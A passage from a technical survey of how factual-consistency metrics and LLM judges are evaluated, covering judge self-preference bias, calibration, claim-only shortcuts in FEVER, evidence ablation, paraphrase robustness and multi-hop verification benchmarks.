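- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models of their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge marked its own family down by 2.8 points.
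- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human ratings and the other judges' average from each judge's scores, and found no preference in any of three families.

The studies disagree partly because bias is hard to separate from quality. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that a judge may prefer answers from its own model family because they are better. The studies also mostly ask which answer is better, which is more a matter of taste than whether a passage supports a claim. They justify checking a consistency judge for this bias, but they do not establish how large it is.

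Misleading cues can also bias a model's answers. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) added cues such as appeals to authority or a stated user preference to factual questions. Accuracy was lowest for DeepSeek-V3 with appeals to authority (50.5%) and highest for Kimi-K2.5 with distracting material (97.0%). Having a second model from the same family review the answer was not enough to remove the bias. The best reviewer from another family depended on the type of cue.

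### Equal scores, different verdicts

Two judges with the same accuracy can lead to different conclusions. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia compared two prompted models and three versions of MiniCheck on LLM-AggreFact, which they divided into 14 datasets. GPT-4 Turbo and the 7B MiniCheck had average balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%, but on five of the datasets they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged as unsupported. On ExpertQA, their balanced accuracies were the same, yet GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck's rates were nearly the reverse.

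Such differences distort estimates of how often a system makes errors. On one set of interview summaries, all five checkers had a balanced accuracy of 68% to 72%, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated one system's share of unsupported sentences by 12.9 points, while two smaller MiniCheck models overestimated the error rates. These estimation errors grow when a single unsupported sentence makes a whole summary count as wrong, and GPT-4 Turbo's largest underestimate then reached 29.8 points.

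Rankings were somewhat more reliable. GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about 26% of the pairs of systems, and MiniCheck about 20%. In these errors, two systems differed significantly according to the checker but not the human labels, or the reverse. No checker ranked a significantly worse system above a better one.

The judge's errors also depended on which model wrote the text. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the room for improvement by 7.3 points for small models, but by only 0.8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It may be biased toward its own model family or, more simply, text from small models may be harder to judge.

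All five checkers relied partly on shared wording. Godbole and Jia grouped claims by the share of their bigrams that also occur in the document. For summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap. They also rejected many supported claims that were worded differently from the document. N-gram metrics have a more severe form of this weakness, which makes them useless on FEVER.

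### Calibrating a judge on human labels

Labelling a sample by hand makes it possible to correct a judge's estimates. If the sample shows that the judge accepts a share *t* of supported claims and a share *f* of unsupported ones, the earlier formula can be solved for the true share:

$$p = \frac{m - f}{t - f}$$

With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, the correction converts a measured score of 69% to the true 70%. It needs only verdicts, so it works for judges that return no probabilities, but it assumes that *t* and *f* are the same for every system.

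Godbole and Jia tested this correction and two ways of choosing a threshold on texts from RAGTruth, using the 7B MiniCheck. They calibrated on one system's texts and estimated the error rates of the other five. These are the average mistakes in those estimates, in percentage points:

| Type of text | No calibration | Corrected with the formula | Threshold for the right error rate | Threshold for the best balanced accuracy |
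|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Choosing the threshold to match the human error rate was the only method that helped every time. The formula usually made results worse, especially after calibration on a system with few errors, because such a system produces too few unsupported claims to estimate *f*. Maximizing balanced accuracy also made results worse because it ignores how rare unsupported claims are, so false alarms can inflate the estimated error rate.

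Godbole and Jia advise developers to check a sample of a judge's verdicts by hand for every new kind of text and every new system. The sample should include unsupported claims that copy most of their wording from the source and supported claims that paraphrase it, because the checkers failed most often on these.

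## Whether a high score shows that the evidence was checked

A metric can score well on FEVER without comparing each claim with its evidence. It may have learned that certain phrases usually occur in false claims, or it may respond to wording rather than meaning. Researchers test for this by changing the evidence so that the correct verdict changes, or by changing the wording in ways that should leave the verdict the same.

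### Labels that show in the claim

Schuster and colleagues trained BERT to predict FEVER's three labels from the claims alone. It labelled 61.7% of the development claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. NSMN, the system by Nie, Chen and Bansal, which had to find its own evidence, reached 69.7%. This eight-point gap understates the value of good evidence, because a BERT model given the annotated sentences reaches about 87%, according to Thorne and Vlachos (2020) in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*.

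BERT had already been pretrained on Wikipedia, so it may have used facts from there to identify some false claims. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained an older model twice, once with word embeddings that encode some world knowledge and once with random ones. Accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1% with the random embeddings, so most of the signal comes from the wording.

To find the phrases responsible, they used a statistic called local mutual information (LMI). For a phrase *w* and a label *l*,

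$$\text{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

The logarithm is large if the label is much more common among claims with the phrase than among claims in general. The factor in front is the share of all phrase occurrences that are this phrase in a claim with this label, and it keeps rare phrases from ranking high. Suppose the claims contain a million two-word phrases, 20% of them in Refuted claims. If "did not" occurs 1,000 times, 830 of them in Refuted claims, its LMI is 0.00083 × log(0.83/0.2), or about 0.0012. A name that occurs twice, both times in Refuted claims, predicts the label perfectly but has an LMI of only 0.000003.

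These are some of the phrases with the highest LMI in FEVER, with the share of their occurrences that have the given label:

| Phrase | Label | Training set | Development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | Refuted | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | Refuted | 90% | 96% |
| failed to | Refuted | 88% | 96% |
| least one | Supported | 90% | 77% |
| at least | Supported | 72% | 48% |
| worked with | NotEnoughInfo | 40% | 56% |

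The cues for Refuted are the most reliable. They are mostly negations, which annotators often added to make a true claim false, even though the interface was designed to discourage this.

### Every claim with both verdicts

A classifier can't use such cues if every claim occurs equally often with each label. Schuster and colleagues built a symmetric test set on this principle, using contrary versions of claims and evidence like those for Telemundo and Aristotle. They paired both versions of each claim with both versions of its evidence:

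| | Evidence: Tim Roth is an English actor and director | Evidence: Tim Roth is an American actor and director |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor | Supported | Refuted |
| Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor | Refuted | Supported |

They started with 239 pairs and ended up with 956. Two people relabelled 285 of these and agreed with the intended labels in 94% of cases.

NSMN's accuracy was 81.8% on FEVER's Supported and Refuted development claims, but 58.7% on the newly written pairs. BERT's fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. Since guessing between two labels gives 50%, both systems seem to have learned little about using evidence.

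That reading is slightly too harsh. NSMN had classified all 239 original pairs correctly, so a system that gave the same verdicts but ignored the evidence would be wrong about the original claim once the evidence changed. It would give the new claim the same verdict with either piece of evidence, and be right only once. It would therefore get one of the three new pairs right, or 33%. NSMN scored higher, so it must have used the evidence for a substantial share of them. The new evidence is also often false in the real world, as in the Tim Roth example, so some errors may come from what a model remembers rather than from cues in the claim.

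### Training against shortcuts

Writing a symmetric training set by hand would have cost too much, so Schuster and colleagues gave some of FEVER's existing examples more weight. If a phrase occurs in eight Refuted claims, one Supported claim and one NotEnoughInfo claim, counting the last two eight times each makes the labels equally common. Claims contain many overlapping phrases, so a program searches for weights that balance the labels as far as possible across all the phrases. With these weights, the share of "did not" claims labelled Refuted fell from 83% to 35%.

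Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, need no list of phrases. They first train a very small model, which tends to pick up shortcuts, and then freeze it. While training the main model, they add the two models' raw scores for each label *j*:

$$e_j = w_j + m_j$$

In this technique, called a product of experts, the small model's score, *w*, is added to the main model's score, *m*, during training. When the small model is confidently right, the sum is already right, so the main model learns little from the example. The main model learns most when the shortcut fails and the small model is confidently wrong, because it then has to outweigh the small model's score. After training, the main model is used alone.

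Thorne and Vlachos instead trained finished models further on about 700 symmetric examples. Such training can overwrite what a model has already learned, so they also tried adding a penalty for changing the parameters that matter most on FEVER:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new examples, $\theta_i^{*}$ is a parameter's old value, and $\theta_i$ is its new value. $F_i$ is an estimate of how sensitive the results on FEVER are to that parameter, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.

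These are the results for BERT, before and after each treatment:

| Treatment | Accuracy on FEVER | Accuracy on symmetric pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Re-weighted examples | 86.2% → 84.6% | 58.3% → 61.6% |
| Product of experts with a small general model | 85.6% → 82.0% | 55.1% → 60.0% |
| Product of experts with a claim-only model | 86.0% → 84.5% | 56.5% → 66.3% |
| Further training on symmetric examples | 86.9% → 78.8% | 74.8% → 87.1% |
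| The same, with the penalty | 86.9% → 82.2% | 74.8% → 85.1% |

Sanh and colleagues quote the result in the third row from other researchers. The last two rows start higher on the symmetric pairs because Thorne and Vlachos used a later release of the test, which pairs each claim with both kinds of evidence. The figures are therefore best compared within a row.

Every treatment lowered accuracy on FEVER. Some loss is expected because FEVER's development claims contain the same cues as its training claims, so a model that ignores those cues gets fewer claims right. Further training caused a larger loss, in part because the symmetric examples have only two labels and the model partly lost its ability to predict NotEnoughInfo.

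### Evidence from Wikipedia's own revisions

VitaminC applies the symmetric idea on a scale large enough for training. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, collected about 200 million revisions of Wikipedia pages. A classifier picked out roughly 305,000 sentence edits that seemed to change a fact, and annotators confirmed 107,056 of them. For each of these, an annotator wrote one claim supported only by the old sentence and another supported only by the new one.

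One revision updates worldwide sales of the Prius from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. One resulting claim is that the Prius sold fewer than 5 million units, and the other is that it sold more. Neither copies a figure from the text. The annotators were told to avoid copying, because otherwise supported claims would have shared more words with their evidence than refuted ones.

The revisions produced 325,724 pairs of claim and evidence. Real edits often involve changing numbers, so the annotators also rewrote evidence for FEVER claims using the symmetric test set's method, which added 163,180 pairs.

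Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay trained ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on different combinations of data. The last column of the table shows how often its verdict changed when they replaced the evidence for a FEVER claim with a version that calls for a different verdict:

| Training data | FEVER | Symmetric test | Adversarial FEVER claims | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 95.1% | 81.2% | 62.0% | 55.5% |
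| FEVER and VitaminC | 94.2% | 91.6% | 68.8% | 85.9% |
| VitaminC | 74.6% | 90.2% | 71.4% | 84.1% |
| MNLI | 65.7% | 72.9% | 49.6% | 56.7% |

The model trained on FEVER alone classified 95% of FEVER's own examples correctly, but it kept the same answer in nearly half the cases where the evidence had changed from supporting a claim to refuting it, or the reverse. Adding VitaminC to the training data corrected most of these errors and lowered accuracy on FEVER by less than one percentage point.

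The gains on the symmetric test and in the last column are partly due to training on similar examples, since a third of VitaminC's pairs come from the same procedure as those tests. The gain was 7 points on the adversarial claims, which are more independent because participants in a later FEVER competition wrote them to defeat FEVER-trained systems. Having more training data doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers kept the training set at 100,000 examples and replaced more and more FEVER examples with VitaminC ones, accuracy on the symmetric and adversarial claims kept rising.

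### Metrics not trained on FEVER

The drop from 86% to 58% applies to models trained on FEVER's labels. A word-overlap metric cannot learn that "did not" signals a false claim, and it fails on FEVER for other reasons. AlignScore could have learned such cues from its 208,000 FEVER examples, but its training data also includes VitaminC, which makes them less useful.

The cues remain in the test claims, however, whatever a metric was trained on. Any metric that gives low scores to negated claims will gain points on FEVER without using the evidence, and NLI models tend to score such claims low. Sanh and colleagues examined 1,000 MNLI training examples on which their small model was confidently wrong. The model had predicted a contradiction in 46% of them, and nearly all of those hypotheses contained a negation.

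In most of the other errors, the model wrongly predicted entailment, usually for texts with many words in common. A larger model, BERT trained on MNLI, had the same weakness. On a test set of sentence pairs with high word overlap, it correctly labeled 98% of the hypotheses that were entailed but only 27% of those that were not. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" contains every word of "the lawyer thanked the judge" but does not entail it. The MNLI row in the table above also shows that a model can be insensitive to changed evidence even if it was never trained on FEVER.

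These are small models from 2020 and 2021, and stronger NLI metrics do better. VitaminC is a more convincing test of them than FEVER because most of its claims appear with both supporting and opposing evidence, so a metric can't do well by judging the claim alone. In *TRUE*, T5-11B trained on ANLI reached an AUC of 88.3 on VitaminC without being trained directly on either dataset.

Newer datasets have their own cues. Usmanova and colleagues trained classifiers on the claims alone in four datasets. The classifiers beat random guessing in macro F1 by 6.5 points on SciFact, 13.7 on AVeriTeC, 15.0 on Climate-FEVER (climate claims checked against Wikipedia) and 26.7 on ClimateCheck (climate claims from social media). On ClimateCheck, they also beat systems that retrieved evidence, partly because those systems often retrieved the wrong documents.

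### Taking the evidence away

Another test removes the evidence instead of replacing it. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, ask a model for a verdict and the numbers of the sentences that justify it. They delete those sentences, ask again, and repeat this four times. A checker that relies on the evidence should switch to NotEnoughInfo. The last two columns give accuracy against the original label as a share of the starting accuracy, so lower is better:

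| Model | Starting accuracy on FEVER | Kept after first deletion | Kept after fourth deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.2% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training on FEVER | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also trained without evidence | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

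The most accurate model is also the one whose verdicts depend least on the evidence. Deng and colleagues attribute such independence from the evidence to knowledge from pretraining, but the result in the fifth row has a simpler explanation. They left NotEnoughInfo claims out of their experiments, so ordinary training never included an example where that was the right answer. The model in the last row was trained on each claim twice, once with its evidence and once without, and learned to answer NotEnoughInfo when the evidence was missing.

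For the untrained models, the result after one deletion is hard to interpret because another sentence may state the same fact. This is less likely after four deletions, so GPT-4o mini's 22% at that point is more worrying than its 45% after one. The test is also stricter than a yes-or-no metric requires. Such a metric still counts a refuted claim as inconsistent when its evidence is removed, so the only errors would be supported claims that stay "supported". The figures combine supported and refuted claims.

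Training Llama without evidence lowered its score by half a point on FEVER and by more elsewhere. On Climate-FEVER, which neither version had trained on, accuracy was 74.9% after training without evidence and 84.5% after ordinary training.

### Rewording that should not matter

If a metric responds to meaning, a faithful paraphrase should get about the same score as the original. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested this on 711 summaries of science fiction stories, European Court of Human Rights judgments and computer science papers. GPT-4o edited each summary in seven ways: it paraphrased the text, simplified it, replaced words with synonyms, made the vocabulary less varied, shortened the text, added an unrelated sentence from the source, or rewrote the text with negations meant to preserve its meaning.

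They scored each version with six metrics. One of these, UniEval, is a T5 model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about the quality of a text. The MiniCheck version was the one with 7 billion parameters. Scores moved most on the legal summaries:

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
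| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC, average of maxima | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| SummaC, learned | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Average MiniCheck and UniEval scores hardly changed after most edits, while paraphrasing lowered the average AlignScore from just above the usual threshold of 0.5 to well below it. These averages understate the instability, because rises and falls on different summaries cancel out. When Mujahid and colleagues averaged the size of the changes regardless of direction, AlignScore was the least stable metric on the legal texts.

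The negated summaries caused the largest drops. MiniCheck and UniEval lost about half their scores in all three collections, and Mujahid and colleagues conclude that the metrics perform poorly on logically equivalent negations.

But many of the negations were probably not equivalent to the original sentences. Mujahid and colleagues had an NLI model compare every edited sentence with the original summary. It found contradictions in 54% to 68% of the negated sentences, depending on the collection, and in no more than about 5% after any other edit. They respond that a summary can keep its overall meaning even if single sentences seem to contradict it. Their printed example doesn't support this, because the original says that the type of model used "primarily depends on the nature of the physical problem" and the edited version says that it does not.

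The low scores from MiniCheck and UniEval may therefore often be correct. Metrics that barely reacted may be wrong, such as AlignScore, which went from 0.18 to 0.20 on the negated story summaries. The true share of changed meanings is unknown because the NLI model was itself trained on MNLI and FEVER, where negation is a cue for contradiction.

No one labelled the summaries by hand, before or after editing, so the study measures the stability of the scores, not their accuracy. A metric that gave every text the same score would look perfectly robust. Mujahid and colleagues also used documents of thousands of words, which they had to search for relevant passages before most of the metrics could score a sentence. Results could be quite different for a FEVER claim with a few sentences of evidence.

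### Harmless edits compared with real corrections

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) had earlier tried similar edits on shorter documents. They also used summaries in which people had found errors and corrected them with as few changes as possible. A good metric should give a summary a higher score after a correction and the same score after a harmless rewording.

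QuestEval scores did not rise meaningfully after corrections. SummaC's learned version, UniEval and AlignScore were often too sensitive to harmless edits. GPT-4o mini, prompted as a judge, distinguished corrections from harmless edits most consistently.

This study has a better example of an equivalent negation. A summary said that an author mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day, and the edited version said that the author did not realize the test was not on that day. Such rewordings often lowered MiniCheck and UniEval scores but affected GPT-4o mini less. Here too, a language model wrote the edits, and Ramprasad and Wallace checked only some of them.

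Adding an irrelevant but accurate source sentence to a faulty summary often raised scores as much as correcting the error did. This is expected of metrics that average over sentences. If two sentences score 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, and adding a copied sentence that scores 1 raises it to 0.67 although the error is still there.

Adding even an empty phrase to a claim can raise its score. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs typical of high-scoring summaries and found "document discusses" among them. Adding "The document discusses" to a claim about water having "structural memory" raised its MiniCheck score from 0.005 to 0.49. A claim about the release date of the PlayStation 4 went from 0.33 to 0.76 on AlignScore when they added a sentence asserting that the summary followed from the document. That sentence scored 0.93 alone, so averaging the two sentences would give only 0.63.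 They chose these examples to be striking, but such additions typically raised the scores of SummaC and the specially trained metrics by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction did. GPT-4o mini's scores hardly changed.

They also sorted summaries by difficulty, using a small classifier that used only surface features such as shared word pairs, shared names and length. Summaries it classified correctly and confidently counted as easy, and those it classified confidently but wrongly counted as hard. Every metric, including the LLM judge, had a lower AUC on the hard summaries. Some of this drop may come from wrong human labels, which are likely to be concentrated among summaries whose labels contradict all the surface features.

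GPT-4o mini is now several generations old, so its steadiness is only a rough guide to current judges. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for LLM judges, covers much the same edits. It paraphrases, reformats, expands and compresses a response, none of which should change the score. It also rewrites the response so that it clearly breaks the grading rules but keeps its topic and structure, which should reverse the judge's verdict. A judge that gave every response the same score would pass the first set of tests and fail the second.

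## Claims that need several pieces of evidence

A single sentence is enough to settle most FEVER claims, but a multi-hop claim requires the checker to combine two or more pieces of evidence. For example, to verify that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, the checker needs one sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank.

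### What each kind of metric does with two sentences

SummaC compares the claim with one source sentence at a time and keeps the highest score. An accurate NLI model might return these invented probabilities:

| Premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The riots occurred in Los Angeles County | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Los Angeles County is the most populous county | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
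| Both sentences together | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

SummaC never tests the combination in the last row, so it scores this true claim 0.06. A better NLI model would not help, because "neutral" is the correct label for each sentence on its own. The claim could pass only if the model supplied the county's rank from its parametric knowledge. SummaC would also give a low score to the false claim that the riots took place in the least populous county, so no threshold reliably separates the two.

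Word overlap can draw on both sentences, which together contain 12 of the claim's 14 words, while each contains only 8. But it misses the link between them, "Los Angeles", which does not appear in the claim. If the evidence placed the riots in Orange County instead, it would no longer support the claim but would still share 12 words with it. Token F1 is higher for the county sentence alone (0.52) than for the complete evidence (0.37), because the complete evidence is longer.

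To check the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, a question-based metric such as Q² might generate the question "Where did the riots take place?" The source's answer is "Los Angeles County" and the claim's is "the most populous county in the USA". The comparison step receives the question and the two answers but not the sentence that connects them. If its NLI model labels the pair neutral, Q² falls back on word overlap and gives about 0.2, since only "county" matches. Q² might also generate the question "What took place in the most populous county?" The answering model can find "the Rodney King riots" only by combining the source sentences. The claim's average score over the two questions is 0.6 if the model finds that answer and 0.1 if it doesn't.

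Whole-document entailment gives the model both sentences at once, and trained checkers and LLM judges usually do the same. The model then has all the evidence it needs, but a correct verdict doesn't prove that it used both sentences, because it might have learned the county's rank in training.

### A small share of FEVER

Thorne and colleagues report that 16.82% of FEVER's claims require several sentences and 12.15% require several pages. A metric can therefore score well on FEVER overall while failing on all such claims. Suppose a metric rejects every supported claim that needs several sentences but classifies 95% of all other claims correctly. If these claims make up 16.82% of the supported claims, its balanced accuracy is still 87%. This helps explain how SummaC could reach an AUC of 93.2 on FEVER in *TRUE*, although training on some FEVER examples may also have helped.

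The proportion is similar in *CFEVER*, a Chinese dataset built in the same way, where about 88% of claims with evidence needed only one page (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024). One claim that needed more was that Nick Berg travelled to the Middle East to look for business. His page says he went to Iraq, so the annotators had to add a sentence from the page on Iraq placing the country in the Middle East. Many people would consider that common knowledge and count one sentence as enough. The number of multi-hop claims in a dataset therefore depends partly on how much the annotators are allowed to take for granted.

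### Longer grounding texts

FEVER's evidence is also short. Its median length in *TRUE* is 44 tokens, compared with 550 for the news articles in FRANK. In a longer text, the relevant sentences are harder to find and can be further apart.

Honovich and colleagues found that the three best metrics got worse when the grounding text was longer than 200 tokens. They pooled every dataset except VitaminC, sorted the examples into six groups by the length of the grounding text, and sampled 1,000 from each group. Even SummaC, a method for long documents, got worse, but T5-11B and Q² still had AUCs above 82.5 on the longest texts, those with more than 500 tokens.

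Length may not be the only cause of the decline. FEVER's longest evidence has 286 tokens, and the dialogue and paraphrase datasets have even shorter texts, so every text longer than that is a news article. The summaries paired with these articles are mostly longer than FEVER claims and contain more facts that could be wrong. Comparing the same claims with short and long versions of their evidence would isolate the effect of evidence length.

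### HoVer: claims that link up to four articles

Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020), in *HoVer*, built a dataset of 26,171 claims that need evidence from two to four Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers turned question-answer pairs from HotpotQA, a multi-hop question-answering dataset, into claims that need two articles. They then made some of these harder by replacing a name with a description from another article:

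| Articles needed | Claim, shortened |
|---|---|
| 2 | Patrick Carpentier races a Ford Fusion, a model introduced for 2006. |
| 3 | The 1997 CART season's Rookie of the Year races a Ford Fusion, a model introduced for 2006. |
| 4 | The 1997 CART season's Rookie of the Year races the model that Trevor Bayne drives, which was introduced for 2006. |

The two-article claim joins two facts that a checker can verify separately. In the longer versions, the checker has to work out who the driver is before it can check what he drives. Splitting a claim into atomic facts helps with the first kind of claim but not the second, because the checker has to find the link between the facts in the evidence.

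To create unsupported claims, workers negated claims or made them more specific or more general, and programs replaced words and names. Other workers labelled the altered claims using only the given evidence. As in FEVER, the line between Refuted and NotEnoughInfo was unclear. In a check of 100 claims, a new annotator matched the majority label 63% of the time with three labels, but 90% of the time after Jiang and colleagues merged Refuted and NotEnoughInfo.

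They then trained BERT on the dataset and tested it on claims with all their evidence supplied. These are the accuracies:

| | 2 articles | 3 articles | 4 articles | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with all the evidence | 79.8% | 83.5% | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| BERT with the claim only | 57.5% | 67.7% | 63.6% | 63.7% |
| People with all the evidence | 92.6% | 88.4% | 87.2% | 90.0% |

BERT did about as well on claims that need evidence from four articles as on claims that need two, but it relied more on cues in the longer claims. Giving it the evidence raised its accuracy by 22 points on two-article claims and by only 15 or 16 points on the others.

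Most of HoVer's difficulty comes from searching for evidence, which a consistency metric does not do. A keyword search that returned 100 articles found all the necessary ones for 80% of the claims that needed two articles, but for only 16% of those that needed four. The best complete system found the evidence and gave the right verdict for 14.9% of claims, compared with 81% for people.

### Where small checkers fall behind

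*CoverBench* (Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues, 2024) tests other kinds of complex reasoning. It adapts existing datasets from several fields, many of them built for tasks such as question answering. Its grounding texts are relatively long, and some contain financial tables or structured data in JSON format. Jacovi and colleagues checked the examples by hand to limit wrong labels, but Seo and colleagues still classed 27 of the 265 examples in their audit as ambiguous.

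After that audit, Seo and colleagues compared models on the different parts of ClearFacts. The general models in this table had nine worked examples in their prompts. The figures are macro F1 scores:

| Model | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact | HoVer | CoverBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 93.2 | 85.3 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83.7 | 89.8 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 93.2 | 79.0 | 71.3 |
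| MiniCheck (7B) | 82.0 | 89.8 | 74.9 | 59.3 |

MiniCheck is 3.4 points behind o1 on both LLM-AggreFact and SciFact, but 10.4 points behind on HoVer and 15.8 on CoverBench. The CoverBench gap may be slightly larger, because Seo and colleagues' breakdown by dataset lists o1's score as 78.5. MiniCheck beats Llama 3.3 70B on LLM-AggreFact but is 4 points behind it on HoVer. A good average on LLM-AggreFact therefore doesn't guarantee good results on multi-hop claims.

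The comparison slightly favours the general models, since Seo and colleagues took some of the worked examples from their own multi-hop training data. Each score also has a margin of error of roughly five or six points, because there are only 281 examples from HoVer and 238 from CoverBench. The gaps between o1 and MiniCheck are large enough to be convincing, but the ranking of models a few points apart is unreliable.

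### Training on chains of facts

Some of the gap comes from training data. MiniCheck's artificial examples already include facts that follow only from a pair of sentences, but ClearCheck, a checker by Seo and colleagues, trains on chains that run across several documents. They generated the chains with Llama 3.1 405B:

1. The model extracts a fact from a Wikipedia page. From the page on computers, it might take the fact that computers can execute programs.
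2. It asks a question about that fact, such as what a computer program is.
3. It retrieves another page and answers the question from it.
4. It repeats these steps to build a list of facts and their documents, then writes a statement that the documents support.
5. To make an unsupported example, Seo and colleagues remove some of the documents or change a detail in the statement.

They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one on 57,000 ANLI examples and the other on the same examples plus 25,200 artificial ones:

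| Training data | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact | HoVer | CoverBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 80.8 | 86.5 | 75.6 | 58.5 |
| ANLI and multi-hop examples (ClearCheck) | 81.1 | 87.5 | 81.0 | 66.0 |

The gains on HoVer and CoverBench are measured against the ANLI-only model, although MiniCheck's scores on both are similar. More training data alone would probably have raised all four scores more evenly. The improvement on CoverBench is more informative because CoverBench includes tables and other formats, while HoVer's claims come from linked Wikipedia pages, as the artificial examples do. ClearCheck closes about half the gap to o1 on both benchmarks.

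ClearCheck is trained to answer either directly or after writing out its reasoning, and Seo and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between the two.

### FactCG and the link that goes missing

In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how often real model-written claims involve linked facts. They had GPT-4o turn each document into a graph, with people and things as points and relations as lines. For each supported claim, they counted the connected relations needed to verify it. In RAGTruth, 57% of claims in business descriptions and news summaries needed at least two relations, as did 49% of claims in answers to questions. The figure was 29% in the examples generated from real documents for MiniCheck.

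These figures can't be compared directly with FEVER's 16.82% because a claim that counts as multi-hop here may need only one sentence of evidence, if that sentence states several relations. But the comparison with MiniCheck's data uses the same method for both, and it suggests that the artificial claims were too simple.

Lei and colleagues used the graphs to make harder training examples. They picked a chain of three or four relations from a document, and GPT-4o wrote a claim that mentioned everything in the chain. For an unsupported example, GPT-4o removed one relation from the document. They also turned question-answer pairs from two multi-hop datasets into claims. MiniCheck used GPT-4 to check whether a shortened document still supported each fact. Lei and colleagues instead assumed that removing a relation removes the support, so their labels don't depend on GPT-4o's judgement. But a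 label will be wrong if GPT-4o leaves the relation in the text or the document implies it elsewhere.

Adding these examples to MiniCheck's training data raised the average balanced accuracy of three language models on LLM-AggreFact: DeBERTa from 74.1% to 77.2%, Flan-T5 from 75.5% to 76.7% and RoBERTa from 74.4% to 75.4%. GPT-4o scored 75.9%. Lei and colleagues trained each model only once and tuned the thresholds for each dataset, so the gains of about one point for Flan-T5 and RoBERTa could be partly due to chance.

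They also tested whether the checkers combine sentences. They took supported claims from WiCE that need at least two sentences of evidence, then removed enough sentences from the document to make every annotated set of evidence incomplete. A checker that relies on the full evidence should accept the claim with the original document and reject it with the shortened one. The first column of figures follows from the other two:

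| Checker | Claims accepted with the original document | Claims accepted with the original and rejected with the shortened document | Acceptances that changed to rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 76% | 13.9% | 18.2% |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa | 71% | 24.4% | 34.3% |
| FactCG, RoBERTa | 45% | 24.4% | 54.0% |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa | 70% | 26.5% | 37.8% |
| FactCG, DeBERTa | 76% | 33.9% | 44.8% |
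| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 78% | 28.9% | 37.0% |
| FactCG, Flan-T5 | 71% | 32.3% | 45.5% |

When a sentence needed to support a claim was removed from the document, MiniCheck still accepted most of the claims it had correctly accepted before, and FactCG still accepted roughly half. These verdicts would be justified only if the checkers found the same information elsewhere in the document. They may instead have relied on wording shared by the claim and the document, or on information learned in training.

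The RoBERTa version of FactCG has the highest figure in the last column, but mainly because it accepts fewer claims. It accepted only 45% of the claims with the original document and got no more pairs right than MiniCheck. The DeBERTa version is better evidence of progress, since it accepted more claims with the original document and got more pairs right.

### Evidence spread through a long source

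When a document is too long for a metric to read whole, a program first has to select passages, and it can separate sentences that belong together. Mujahid and colleagues tested how much this matters on the same legal, scientific and fictional texts as in their rewording tests. For each summary sentence, they retrieved the most similar source sentences, added up to two neighbours on each side, and kept the highest score from any passage. These are the average scores for the legal summaries:

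| Metric | No neighbours | One on each side | Two on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| MiniCheck | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| UniEval | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| SummaC, average of maxima | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
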